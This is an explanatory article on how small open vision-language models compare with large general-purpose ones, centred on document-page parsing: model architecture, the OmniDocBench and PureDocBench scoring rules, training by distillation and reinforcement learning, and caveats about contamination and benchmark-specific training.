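# Small open vision-language models and larger systems on specialised tasks

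## Vision-language models and what it means to match a larger one

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text, such as the answer to a question about a photograph, a transcript of a scanned page, or the coordinates of a button on a screen. People usually measure a model's size by its number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Some VLMs with published counts have about a trillion parameters. Developers also release much smaller VLMs, with fewer than ten billion, and the smallest run on a phone. They often report that one of these small models matches or beats a far larger one at a particular job. For example, they currently report this for models of about one billion parameters that transcribe document pages. To judge such a report, readers need to know something about how a VLM works and exactly what the report claims, because different claims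 of this kind need very different evidence.

### From pixels to an answer

Textbook accounts such as *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) divide a VLM into a vision encoder, a language model and a mechanism that connects them. Following one picture through Gemma 3, an open model family that Google DeepMind released in 2025, shows what each part does, and *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the figures.

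The picture measures 896 by 896 pixels. The model cuts it into a 64 by 64 grid of square patches, each 14 pixels on a side, for a total of 4,096. The vision encoder, a network of about 417 million parameters, turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that represents what the patch shows. The model then averages neighbouring vectors in groups of sixteen, which leaves 256. Finally, the connector, which in this model is a single matrix multiplication, converts each of the 256 vectors to the length that the language model uses internally.

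The results are image tokens. A language model also handles text as tokens (words or pieces of words, each with its own vector), and from this point on it processes both kinds in much the same way. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes the same process in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL, where the patch vectors enter the context "like the embedding of any other token". The language model processes the image and question together and generates its answer as text, one token at a time, even when the answer contains coordinates or table markup.

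Most models in this field follow this three-part plan, with some exceptions. MOSS-VL keeps image tokens out of its ordinary text layers and adds twelve special layers that draw information from them, according to the *MOSS-VL Technical Report* (2026). The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 has no vision encoder. Instead, raw image patches pass through a single matrix of 35 million parameters straight into the language model, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026).

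### Where the parameters sit

Nearly all the parameters of a large VLM are in its language model. The parameter counts below come from the Gemma 4 report, the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), *Molmo and PixMo* (Deitke, Clark and colleagues, 2024) and *SmolVLM* (Marafioti, Zohar and colleagues, 2025).

| Model | Vision encoder | Whole model | Encoder's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLM-256M | 93 million | 256 million | 36% |
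| SmolVLM-2.2B | 400 million | 2.2 billion | 18% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 290 million | 8.0 billion | 4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 550 million | 31 billion | 2% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 400 million | 235 billion | 0.2% |

In practice, a "small VLM" is a VLM with a small language model. Qwen3-VL, for example, uses the same type of encoder in its 8-billion and 235-billion-parameter versions. A smaller language model can still weaken performance on visual tasks. In *Downscaling Intelligence*, Endo and Yeung-Levy (2025) kept the encoder fixed, shrank only the language model, and found that performance fell most on the tasks that rely most on vision.

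### Why image tokens are a separate matter

An 896-pixel image becomes 256 tokens in Gemma 3, 1,024 in Qwen2.5-VL and 784 in Qwen3-VL, according to the formulas in *VTCBench* (2025). If small print is lost before the image reaches the language model, extra parameters in the language model cannot recover it.

Deitke and colleagues built several variants of one 7-billion-parameter configuration of their Molmo model. The variant given a single low-resolution view of each image averaged 62.8 over eleven benchmarks. Adding several overlapping close-up crops raised the average to 76.9, a gain of 14 points. In the same paper, moving from the 7-billion to the 72-billion version gained about 4 points.

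How much the extra tokens help depends on the task. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) describes a model that turns images and text into vectors for search. When its developers varied the token budget, scores on document pages kept rising well past 280 tokens per image, while the average for general images began to level off at 280.

Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, fitted a formula to the relation, using 26 open models from the Qwen and InternVL families and four benchmarks of high-resolution images:

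$$L(N,R) = e_{\infty} + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{R^{\beta}}$$

Here L is the share of questions the model gets wrong, N the number of parameters in the language model and R the number of image tokens. The fitted constants A, B, α and β set how fast each kind of error shrinks, and e∞ is the error that remains however large N and R grow. Because the terms are added, a larger language model reduces only the middle term, and more image tokens reduce only the last. A formula that multiplied the two effects fitted the 650 measurements worse, with 53% more squared error. The additive formula fits some of the measurements only loosely, and N excludes the encoder's parameters, although the encoder often differs between the larger and smaller models of a series.

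Comparing models "at the same resolution" can mislead, because two models given identical files may process very different amounts of image data. InternVL cuts an image into at most twelve tiles and chooses the number mainly by the image's shape. When Zhao and colleagues raised the image size from 224 to 2,048 pixels, InternVL's tile count stayed the same for 70% of questions, while the token count in the Qwen models grew at least 34-fold.

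### Small, open and specialist

*Small* here means fewer than about ten billion parameters, though the word has no settled meaning. Hugging Face's overview *Vision Language Models (Better, faster, stronger)* (2025) often uses it for models under two billion, while *SciFigPlag-Bench* (2026) calls models of two to four billion small and those of eight to fifteen billion medium. A model's size also depends on which parameters are counted. Gemma 4 E4B has 4.5 billion "effective" parameters but 8 billion in total, because the lower figure leaves out large lookup tables. Another Gemma 4 model activates only 3.8 billion parameters for each token, but the computer must still store all 26 billion.

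An *open-weight* model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run, whatever its maker discloses about the data or code. A *fully open* model also comes with its training data and training code. A *proprietary* or *closed* model is available only through its maker's service. Models in the fully open category vary in how open their components are. Two of the four original Molmo models, including the strongest, use Alibaba's Qwen2 language model, whose training data is not public. Only a version with a different encoder and a fully open language model is open in every component. *Molmo2* (Clark, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents the successor family, which also includes one variant with a fully open language model.

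A *specialist* model is trained or tuned mainly for one family of tasks. A *general-purpose* model is meant for any task, and testers run it without tuning it for the one being tested. A model can be small, open or specialist without being either of the others. For example, some open-weight models have 397 billion parameters, and a specialist can be any size.

### How developers train and test these models

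*Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on examples of the target task, such as page images paired with correct transcripts. It takes far less compute than training from scratch, and most specialist models are made this way.

In *reinforcement learning with an automatic check*, the model attempts a task several times, a program scores each attempt (for example, by checking whether the predicted click landed inside the right button), and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. This method suits tasks whose answers a program can verify, and it doesn't require worked answers for the model to copy.

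*Distillation* means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Google DeepMind used it to train Gemma 3, according to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). Deitke and colleagues argue that many open-weight VLMs are also in effect distilled from proprietary ones, because they were trained on image captions that proprietary models generated.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test items with reference answers and a scoring rule. Many also include a separate set of training examples. Training on these is legitimate, but it teaches a model the benchmark's conventions as well as the skill. For example, ChartQA, a test about charts, requires numbers to be written without commas, so a model that was not trained on its examples may lose points for using commas.

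*Contamination* is the presence of test items, or close copies, in a model's training data. A contaminated model may reproduce an answer without using the image, so its score overstates its skill. Developers filter their data to prevent this, as Google DeepMind did for Gemma 4, but outsiders have a hard time checking for contamination if the data is secret.

An *evaluation harness* is the prompts, image handling, tools, settings and scoring code used to test a model. Deitke and colleagues warn that these details can shift a result by around 10%, and that developers often don't publish them. Many claims that a small model matches a larger one are based on smaller differences.

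### Four claims that often pass for one

The narrowest claim is that a small specialist model beats a large general-purpose one on a single benchmark. One careful experiment can establish this if it tests both models on the same items, uses an evaluation setup that disadvantages neither, and gives some assurance that the test items weren't in the training data. Such results are common and often true. They show that the specialist has learned to handle the kind of items and answers that benchmark uses.

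One benchmark cannot show whether a small model is better than a larger one at the task as a whole. *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?* (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical image questions, most of them from the SLAKE benchmark. The model's score on SLAKE's open-ended questions rose from 37.2% to as much as 83.0%, but its score on VQA-RAD, another benchmark for the same task, fell from 38.1% to below 30%. Showing that a model is better at the task requires several benchmarks by different makers, new test items, and images in the same condition as those users will supply.

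A third claim is that a small *general-purpose* model equals a large one overall. Supporting it requires a broad set of tests, including knowledge and reasoning, and a comparison with large models of the same date. Many such claims fail the second requirement. On the four vision tests for which the Gemma 4 report gives both scores, the small E4B matches or beats the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 from the year before, although E4B wrote out its reasoning before answering and Gemma 3 did not. E4B is well behind the 31-billion-parameter model of its own generation, scoring 52.6 against 76.9 on MMMU Pro, a test of college-level questions with images. The Gemma 3 announcement similarly described its 4-billion version as "competitive with" the 27-billion Gemma 2. These comparisons between generations mostly reflect a year or so of progress.

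Testing the claim that open models equal closed ones, which is separate from claims about size, requires comparing the best open model of any size with the best closed model available at the time, over many tasks. Current results depend heavily on the task. *RRS-10K* (2026) tested 43 models on rare scenes in aerial and satellite images. The leading open models came close to the closed ones, though Google's Gemini-3-Flash ranked first. On *OMIBench* (2026), a benchmark of olympiad problems that span several images, the best closed model was about 15% more accurate than the best open ones.

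*Lost in Reality* (2026) tested models on clean figures and then on the same material in everyday images, where it was sometimes rotated or had tiny text. All 23 open models lost between 7.6 and 15.0 points, and the largest, with 397 billion parameters, lost 10.6. The three strongest closed models lost 1.6 to 4.4 points, but a fourth lost 14.6, so being closed does not guarantee a smaller loss. A small open model can therefore trail a closed one for reasons that a larger open model would share.

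### Early history of the claim, 2023–2025

Newer models have long overtaken the ones in this part, but the form of the claims has changed little.

*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, April 2023) introduced LLaVA, which joined an existing vision encoder to an existing language model with one trainable matrix. Liu and colleagues first trained only the matrix, on 595,000 captioned images, and then trained the matrix and language model together on 158,000 examples that GPT-4 had written from captions and lists of object positions. They reported that LLaVA reached 85.1% of GPT-4's score on 90 questions about images. GPT-4 answered from written descriptions instead of the images, and it also graded both sets of answers. On a harder set of images, LLaVA reached 67.3% of GPT-4's score. Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaVA for ScienceQA, a benchmark of school science questions,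 where the 7-billion-parameter version scored 89.84% and GPT-4 scored 82.69%. This is the narrowest of the four claims, and GPT-4 again worked without the images.

The first Molmo, released by the Allen Institute for AI in September 2024, was a stronger example. Its developers collected its training data without using other VLMs. Molmo-7B-D averaged 77.3 on eleven benchmarks, against 71.1 for OpenAI's GPT-4V and 78.5 for its GPT-4o, and human raters also placed it between the two. It led GPT-4o by 84.8 to 59.6 on a counting test that Molmo's developers had built, but trailed by 45.3 to 69.1 on MMMU, which tests college-level knowledge. Without the counting test, its average is about four points below GPT-4o's instead of about one. The 72-billion-parameter version ranked second to GPT-4o in the developers' own human evaluation, but behind several proprietary models on the independent Chatbot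 Arena.

SmolVLM followed in April 2025. Marafioti and colleagues reported that its 256-million-parameter version, which needs less than one gigabyte of graphics memory, beat the 80-billion-parameter Idefics, a model eighteen months older, on nearly every benchmark they compared. Idefics scored higher on MMMU (42.3% against 29.0%) and on the science diagrams of AI2D (56.3% against 46.4%). The SmolVLM team attributed those two results to the reasoning that a large language model supplies. Within the SmolVLM family, the average score still rose with size, from 44.0% for the 256-million-parameter version to 59.8% for the 2.2-billion-parameter version.

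## Reading document pages with models of about one billion parameters

Document parsing means turning a page image into structured text that keeps the page's tables, formulas and reading order. Companies use it to make scanned reports searchable and to prepare training text for language models. The case for small open models is strongest on this task. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *OvisOCR2 Technical Report* that their 0.8-billion-parameter model scores 96.58 out of 100 on version 1.6 of OmniDocBench, a widely used public benchmark. In *MinerU2.5-Pro*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) measured 92.85 on the same version for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 83.61 for InternVL3.5, an open model with 241 billion parameters. How much this lead matters depends on which pages the benchmark contains and how it counts errors.

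### What OmniDocBench contains

Ouyang, Qu and colleagues (2025) built the first version of *OmniDocBench* from more than 200,000 PDF documents. They grouped the pages by appearance, sampled 6,000 varied ones and narrowed these to 981 pages of nine types: academic papers, books, textbooks, magazines, newspapers, handwritten notes, financial reports, exam papers and slides. The annotations record each page region's location, type and place in the reading order. They also include the text, the formulas in LaTeX (a typesetting code) and the tables in HTML and LaTeX. Existing models drafted the annotations, with GPT-4o supplying the tables. Annotators then corrected the drafts, and three researchers repaired items that failed to render, though some errors remain.

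The model returns each page as Markdown, a plain-text format with simple marks for headings and lists. The scoring program uses pattern matching to extract tables, displayed formulas and code blocks. It treats the rest as paragraphs, including formulas inside a line of text. Then it matches each piece of the model's output to its counterpart in the annotation. It discards pictures, so describing them doesn't raise a model's score.

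Version 1.5 of the benchmark has 1,355 pages. Wang and colleagues, whose group in Shanghai also made the original benchmark, created version 1.6 by adding 296 hard pages and changing how the scoring program matches a model's output to the annotations. Under v1.5, a model could transcribe a three-line formula perfectly and still score close to zero if it wrote each line as a separate formula and the annotators had marked all three as one. The v1.6 program tries different ways of splitting and rejoining the model's lines and keeps the match that scores best.

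The rule change from v1.5 to v1.6 has a large effect on scores. *Boosting Document Parsing Efficiency and Performance with Coarse-to-Fine Visual Processing* (Cui, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists MinerU2.5, an earlier model from the Shanghai group, at 90.67 on v1.5. Wang and colleagues measured 93.23 for it on the same 1,355 pages under the v1.6 rules, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

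### How the score works

The overall score on v1.6 gives equal weight to text, formulas and tables, as Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OvisOCR3 Technical Report*, explain:

$$\text{Overall} = \frac{(1 - \text{text edit distance}) \times 100 + \text{formula CDM} + \text{table TEDS}}{3}$$

*Text edit distance* is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the model's text into the reference text, divided by the length of the longer text. A distance of zero means the two texts are identical.

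*CDM* (character detection matching), the method in *Image Over Text* (2025), scores formulas by comparing images of them. The same formula can be written correctly in LaTeX in several ways, so comparing the code would penalise right answers. CDM renders the predicted and reference formulas as images and matches their characters, taking position into account. The score is twice the number of matched characters divided by the total number of characters in the two images.

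*TEDS* (tree-edit-distance-based similarity) compares a model's table with the correct one, treating each as a tree of rows that contain cells. Each added or deleted row or cell adds 1 to the distance between the trees, and each misread cell adds the edit distance between its text and the correct text. TEDS is 1 minus the total distance divided by the number of nodes in the larger tree. The formula above uses CDM and TEDS on a scale from 0 to 100.

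Take a small page with one paragraph, one formula and one table:

- The paragraph has 200 characters and the model gets 4 of them wrong. The edit distance is 0.02, so the text scores 98.0.
- The formula is *a*² + *b*² = *c*², which has eight characters. The model leaves off the last exponent, so seven characters match. CDM is 2 × 7 / (8 + 7), or 93.3.
- The table has three rows and two columns, which makes ten nodes: one table, three rows and six cells. The model reads a price of 12.50 as 12.60. One wrong character in five costs 0.2, and TEDS is 1 − 0.2/10, or 98.0.

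Overall is (98.0 + 93.3 + 98.0) / 3, or 96.4. This is close to the leading models' scores, even though the transcribed page contains a false formula and a wrong price. If the model had read the price correctly but dropped a whole row, TEDS would have been 70 and Overall 87.1. Lost structure lowers the score much more than wrong digits do, although wrong digits might matter more in accounting.

The program averages each of the three measures separately over the whole benchmark, then combines the averages. Tables therefore make up a third of the overall score, even though the first version had only 428 of them, compared with almost 16,000 text paragraphs. Reading order has a separate edit distance, which the overall score doesn't include.

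### Layout first: PaddleOCR-VL

PaddleOCR-VL, from Baidu, divides the work between two networks. The first is an object detector that draws a box around each region and labels it as text, table, formula or chart. An added component predicts, for every pair of boxes, which one a person would read first. The system then crops each region and passes it to the second network, a VLM with 0.9 billion parameters, which is the size stated for the whole system. The VLM transcribes one crop at a time, writing formulas in LaTeX and turning charts into tables of data. The system then joins the transcripts in the predicted order.

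The design takes advantage of how much of a page is empty. In OmniDocBench v1.5, Cui and colleagues found that regions with content cover about 39% of a slide and 60% of a newspaper page. Cropping removes the rest, so the VLM can process small print at full resolution without using image tokens on blank paper. PaddleOCR-VL scored 92.62 on v1.5 with 2,561 image tokens, while MinerU2.5 scored 90.67 with 3,256.

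The VLM combines a vision encoder from an existing model with a language model of 0.3 billion parameters. Cui and colleagues trained it on 29 million image-text pairs and then on 2.7 million examples of reading text, tables, formulas and charts. An older document-parsing system drafted the labels, larger VLMs corrected them, and a filter removed invented text. The team tested the model on pages they had labelled by hand, then generated synthetic examples of whatever it got wrong.

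In a layout-first system, the VLM never receives a table that the detector misses. Lu and colleagues measured how often systems missed tables on a private set of pages with complex tables. Four layout-first systems missed between 13% and 17% of the tables, while Lu and colleagues' one-pass model missed 8%. They built the test themselves, so the exact gap may not hold elsewhere, but the mechanism is plausible.

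### The whole page in one pass: OvisOCR2

OvisOCR2, from Alibaba, takes the full page image and writes a single Markdown document, marking each picture with a tag that gives its coordinates. There is only one model to run, and it can use the whole page as context for every word. But the output can be thousands of tokens long, and models sometimes get stuck repeating themselves when they write that much. The sample code from ATH-MaaS, the Alibaba team that publishes the model, trims repeated endings. The team also advises users to check results by hand in critical applications.

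Lu and colleagues started from Qwen3.5-0.8B, the smallest model in a general-purpose family, and put most of their work into the training data and the order of the training steps.

Two rival parsers, PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 and MinerU2.5-Pro, transcribed a large collection of real documents. Fixed rules converted their output to one Markdown style and removed malformed tables, empty blocks and repeated text. People then compared random samples from each subset with the original images, and the team dropped any subset with frequent errors.

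**Synthetic pages.** A model trained on real pages labelled by other models can learn their mistakes. To get exact labels, the team collected pages that had caused errors and had a multimodal model imitate their layout in HTML, the code of web pages. A software agent turned each imitation into many variants with different text, numbers and table structures. A browser rendered each variant as an image, and a program derived the correct Markdown from the same HTML, so the label needed no transcription.

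**Supervised tuning.** The team trained the 0.8-billion-parameter model on all these pages for two passes. They also trained a 4-billion-parameter model from the same family for a fifth of a pass, to use later as a teacher.

Only the 4-billion-parameter model was trained with reinforcement learning. The automatic check scored each transcript by the average of text accuracy, CDM and TEDS, leaving out any element the page did not contain. The team favoured pages on which the model occasionally did much better than its average, since those give it something to learn from. When they tried the same training directly on the 0.8-billion-parameter model, its table scores became unstable.

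**On-policy distillation.** Instead of copying the teacher's finished pages, the small model, the student, wrote each page itself. At each position *t* in its output, the 4-billion teacher supplied the probabilities it would have given to the student's most likely next tokens. Training minimised the average difference between the two sets of probabilities:

$$L = \frac{1}{|I|} \sum_{t \in I} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar{p}_t \,\|\, \bar{q}_t)$$

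In this formula, *I* is the set of output positions, and p̄ and q̄ are the student's and teacher's probabilities, both rescaled over the same short list of tokens. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two agree and large when the student gives a high probability to a token that has a low probability under the teacher. Training therefore corrects the student where its own output goes wrong, which copying perfect pages would not do.

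**Model fusion.** The team trained several variants with different data mixtures and settings, then used a weighted average of their parameters as the final model.

### New data for an old architecture: MinerU2.5-Pro

MinerU2.5-Pro is the closest of the models here to a controlled experiment. Wang and colleagues kept the 1.2-billion-parameter architecture of MinerU2.5, which uses one model for both layout and reading, and changed only the data and training. The score on v1.6 rose from 92.98 to 95.69.

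The main training set grew from under 10 million to 65.5 million samples. Wang and colleagues sometimes call the samples pages, but their breakdown shows that most are single regions: 21 million of text, 13 million of formulas and 11.5 million of tables. The set also includes 14 million layout samples and 6 million charts and other images.

There were too many samples to label by hand, so the team ran MinerU2.5, PaddleOCR-VL and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL on each one. If MinerU2.5 agreed with at least one of the others, the team accepted the shared answer as the label. The most valuable samples were those on which the other two models agreed with each other but not with MinerU2.5, because they showed a weakness in MinerU2.5 and supplied a likely correction. When all three disagreed, the team rendered a proposed formula or table as an image, and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL compared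 it with the original and fixed the differences. Human experts labelled the remaining samples by correcting drafts from Gemini 3 Pro, producing 192,000 labelled hard samples.

| Training stage | Overall on v1.6 | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| MinerU2.5 (starting point) | 92.98 | |
| Training on 65.5 million samples | 94.29 | +1.31 |
| Fine-tuning on 3.9 million samples, including the 192,000 hard ones | 95.25 | +0.96 |
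| Reinforcement learning | 95.69 | +0.45 |

Wang and colleagues attribute the whole gain to data, which slightly overstates its role, because the last 0.45 points came from reinforcement learning. The new model also processed nearly five times as many examples as MinerU2.5, which had gone through 6.9 million samples twice in the corresponding stage. The experiment shows that the architecture could perform better, but it cannot separate the effect of cleaner labels from that of more training.

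About two thirds of the gain came from tables, where TEDS rose from 87.88 to 93.42. The team set the proportions of its training tasks partly by their weight in the OmniDocBench score, so the gain could be smaller on a benchmark that weights those tasks differently.

The new hard pages may also favour MinerU2.5-Pro. On the 1,355 older pages, it scored 96.12 and GLM-OCR, a 0.9-billion-parameter rival, scored 96.19. Its overall lead comes from the 296 hard pages, where it scored 94.08 and GLM-OCR scored 92.01. Wang and colleagues kept those pages out of its training, but they drew them from the same pool of three-way disagreements as the expert-labelled samples, so the model was trained on similar pages.

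### GLM-OCR, TeleOCR and Xiaomi-OCR-0

GLM-OCR also finds the layout first. Its main technical difference is that it predicts several tokens at once, which makes it faster.

TeleOCR, a 1.2-billion-parameter model from China Telecom, addresses photographed pages. On a curved or folded sheet, a rectangular crop cuts off some lines and includes parts of others. In *TeleOCR*, Cai, Zou and colleagues (2026) therefore trained their model to outline each region with a series of points, placed more densely where the paper bends. They made the training images by distorting flat pages with known mappings, which also gave them the correct outlines. For tables, the model learned to produce the empty grid before the contents of the cells. Its table score on v1.6, 97.05, is the highest of the models here. Its formula score, 96.36, is lower than OvisOCR2's 97.53, and Cai and colleagues trace most of its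 formula errors to regions that TeleOCR divides differently from the annotators.

Cai and colleagues also tested whether Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose model with 235 billion parameters, could check labels. Its recall was below 40% on their own test set, so they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model instead. The low recall gives some reason to doubt the automatic corrections behind MinerU2.5-Pro, which relied on Qwen3-VL at the same size, although the two teams used it differently.

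Xiaomi-OCR-0 starts from the same 0.8-billion-parameter base as OvisOCR2 and trains on about 170 million samples. According to the *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026), eight specialist models, including TeleOCR, OvisOCR2, GLM-OCR and MinerU2.5-Pro, labelled the document regions. The developers took the label from the three models that agreed best with the rest and used a 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 to correct the disputed cases. The model's main OmniDocBench result relies on a separate layout detector, which is not included in the 0.8 billion parameters. The model has the highest formula score, 98.50. The developers suggest that using CDM to choose among formula labels may have contributed to this strength.

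The Xiaomi team also applied reinforcement learning directly to the small model, an approach Lu and colleagues had found unstable. In the team's comparison, distillation from several teachers reached competitive parsing scores with less computation, but a longer run of direct reinforcement learning scored higher. For OvisOCR3, the October 2026 successor to OvisOCR2, Xia and colleagues distilled five 4-billion-parameter teachers into one 0.8-billion-parameter model and then applied reinforcement learning to it.

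### Scores on version 1.6 and who ran them

In the table, "benchmark's makers" means Wang and colleagues, who tested all the competing models in their paper with the same scoring code. Lu and colleagues took the figure for PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 from its developers' report, and they also give the leaderboard figure for Kimi K2.5.

| Model | Parameters | Overall, v1.6 | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|
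| TeleOCR | 1.2 billion | 96.87 | Its developers |
| Xiaomi-OCR-0 | 0.8 billion, plus layout detector | 96.83 | Its developers |
| OvisOCR3 | 0.8 billion | 96.74 | Its developers |
| OvisOCR2 | 0.8 billion | 96.58 | Its developers |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 | 0.9 billion | 96.33 | Its developers |
| MinerU2.5-Pro | 1.2 billion | 95.69 | Its developers, also the benchmark's makers |
| GLM-OCR | 0.9 billion | 95.15 | Benchmark's makers |
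| PaddleOCR-VL | 0.9 billion | 94.11 | Benchmark's makers |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Not published | 93.70 | OvisOCR3's developers |
| Ovis2.6-30B-A3B | 30 billion | 93.62 | Benchmark's makers |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Not published | 92.85 | Benchmark's makers |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Not published | 92.58 | Benchmark's makers |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 235 billion | 89.78 | Benchmark's makers |
| GPT-5.2 | Not published | 86.52 | Benchmark's makers |
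| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 84.53 | Public leaderboard |
| InternVL3.5-241B | 241 billion | 83.61 | Benchmark's makers |

The order of the top four means little, because they lie within 0.29 points of each other and two published scores for one model can differ by almost as much. Wang and colleagues report 90.50 for dots.ocr, a 3-billion-parameter parser, while the public leaderboard lists 90.77, and the whole difference comes from the formula component. Two of the top four find the layout first and the other two transcribe the page in one pass, so neither design has a clear advantage on this benchmark.

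Recalculating the overall score from its components can also reveal copying errors. Cai and colleagues list an overall score of 94.74 for HunyuanOCR-1.5, another small parser, but the component scores beside it are those of PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 and would give 96.3. Their paper also says TeleOCR has the lowest text and reading-order errors, although its own table shows lower ones for OvisOCR2.

The gap between the small specialists and the large general-purpose models is much bigger than these discrepancies. Even the far smaller OpenDoc-0.1B, with about 100 million parameters, scored 90.64 when Wang and colleagues tested it, ahead of Qwen3-VL-235B and GPT-5.2. However, it falls far behind large models on the newer pages of PureDocBench.

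These comparisons are uneven, however, because GPT-5.2 and the two Gemini models date from 2025, while the five highest-scoring small models appeared between June and October 2026. Xia and colleagues ran the fairest comparison by date, between the small model OvisOCR3 and Qwen3.8-Max. OvisOCR3 leads by 3.0 points, and more than half of that lead comes from tables.

### Where the lead comes from

Character recognition does not seem to be the large models' weakness. Wang and colleagues also cropped regions using the annotated boxes and tested models on them, so no model had to work out the layout. On these crops, MinerU2.5-Pro had a text edit distance of 0.019, and Qwen3.5, a general-purpose model with 397 billion parameters, had 0.020.

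Tests in the *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* support the same conclusion, because the best large models read isolated tables and formulas about as well as the small specialists do. On the tables of PubTabNet, Xiaomi-OCR-0 scored 92.27 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 91.40. On the formulas of UniMER-Test, Xiaomi-OCR-0 scored 97.84 and the large Qwen3.5 scored 97.80. Weaker large models trailed, with GPT-5.2 scoring 84.40 on the tables. Much of the gap on full pages therefore probably comes from dividing the page into regions and writing the result in the form the scoring program expects.

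The specialist models OvisOCR2, MinerU2.5-Pro, TeleOCR and Xiaomi-OCR-0 were all trained by reinforcement learning with text edit distance, CDM and TEDS as rewards, the same three measures used in the benchmark's overall score. This is legitimate, because a user who wants correct tables also benefits from a model trained for high TEDS. But the benchmark is then comparing models trained on its scoring rules with models that mostly were not.

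The small models also get part of their skill from large ones. Large general-purpose models corrected labels for PaddleOCR-VL, MinerU2.5-Pro and Xiaomi-OCR-0, and a multimodal model wrote the page templates for OvisOCR2. Developers could not easily have built the small parsers without these models, although the finished parsers can run on their own.

The advantage is also specific to transcription. Xiaomi-OCR-0 averages 83.2 on five benchmarks of questions about documents, charts and other images with text, compared with 72.9 for its base model and 84.9 for Qwen3.5-4B, a general-purpose model five times the size of Xiaomi-OCR-0.

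## The same document models on new pages and under other scoring rules

OmniDocBench has been public since late 2024, and several small parsers were trained with rewards that copy its three measures. Their lead on it could therefore reflect familiarity with its pages and scoring program as well as better reading. Researchers have checked this by testing the same models on new pages and rescoring their output under different rules. The lead shrinks or disappears in some of these tests, especially on photographed pages, although the best small parsers stay close to the best large models.

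### How PureDocBench makes its pages

*How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) introduces PureDocBench, a set of 1,475 pages that its developers generated rather than collected. They chose 66 types of document in ten fields, including finance, medicine, law and logistics, and wrote instructions for each type that set the layout, the language and the number of tables and formulas. Language models wrote each page as web-page code. People rejected broken or repetitive pages, and a browser turned the rest into images. A language model extracted the correct answers from the same code, so readers can check any answer against it. The developers also checked the answers with software and several rounds of human review.

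Each page comes in three versions that share the same answers, which makes 4,425 images:

- The clean version is the browser's own image.
- The digitally degraded version imitates one of ten kinds of damage, such as fax printing, bleeding ink, heavy compression or the shadow in the fold of a book.
- The physically captured version is a phone photograph of a printout, a photocopy or a monitor, or a screenshot compressed by a social media service.

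The pages are much fuller than OmniDocBench's. Tables appear on 79% of them, compared with 26% in OmniDocBench, and the median page has 1,960 characters of text, compared with 896. They include invoices, medical records and contracts, which OmniDocBench lacks. But generated pages can't substitute for handwriting, historical scans or badly damaged paper, and almost all of the text is Chinese or English.

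The pages were new when the developers tested the first 40 models in May 2026. The developers then published everything, and the September version of their paper extends the results to 58 models. The newer models could have trained on the pages, so their results are less protected against contamination. The developers can generate a fresh set of pages from the same instructions.

### Scores on the three versions

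The developers apply OmniDocBench's overall formula to each version of the pages and average the three results. The general-purpose model GLM-5.3-Flash averages 79.69, and TeleOCR, which has 1.2 billion parameters, averages 78.55. Claude Opus 5, a large proprietary model from Anthropic, averages 77.07, and OvisOCR2 averages 75.10. The table gives the separate scores of some of the first 40 models. "Multi-stage" specialists find the layout first.

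| Model | Type | Parameters | Clean | Digital damage | Physical capture | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | General-purpose | 122 billion | 76.14 | 76.34 | 69.85 | 74.11 |
| FD-RL | One-pass specialist | 4 billion | 78.38 | 76.33 | 67.04 | 73.92 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | General-purpose | 9 billion | 73.87 | 73.34 | 65.45 | 70.89 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | General-purpose | Not published | 70.04 | 69.28 | 71.98 | 70.43 |
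| Kimi K2.6 | General-purpose | 1 trillion | 72.32 | 69.95 | 68.02 | 70.10 |
| MinerU2.5-Pro | Multi-stage specialist | 1.2 billion | 75.87 | 71.77 | 62.56 | 70.07 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | General-purpose | 4 billion | 73.45 | 72.53 | 63.47 | 69.82 |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 | Multi-stage specialist | 0.9 billion | 73.01 | 66.73 | 60.50 | 66.75 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | General-purpose | 397 billion | 69.12 | 68.34 | 62.70 | 66.72 |
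| GLM-OCR | Multi-stage specialist | 0.9 billion | 68.65 | 63.06 | 58.31 | 63.34 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | General-purpose | 0.8 billion | 60.77 | 59.28 | 47.93 | 55.99 |

MinerU2.5-Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro have nearly the same average, but MinerU2.5-Pro is almost six points ahead on clean pages and more than nine behind on captured ones, so they would suit different users. GLM-OCR beat Gemini 3 Pro by 2.3 points on OmniDocBench v1.6, but here it trails the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro on all three versions. OpenDoc-0.1B, which outscored GPT-5.2 on OmniDocBench, averages only about 52 here.

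Scores also vary by type of document. Across 39 models, the average is 81.4 on academic pages and 42.0 on certificates, which combine forms, seals and scattered blocks of text. Among the first 40 models, seven different ones lead in at least one of the ten fields, including FD-RL on certificates and Gemini 3.1 Pro on business documents. A company that processes one type of document would learn more from the scores for that type than from a model's overall average.

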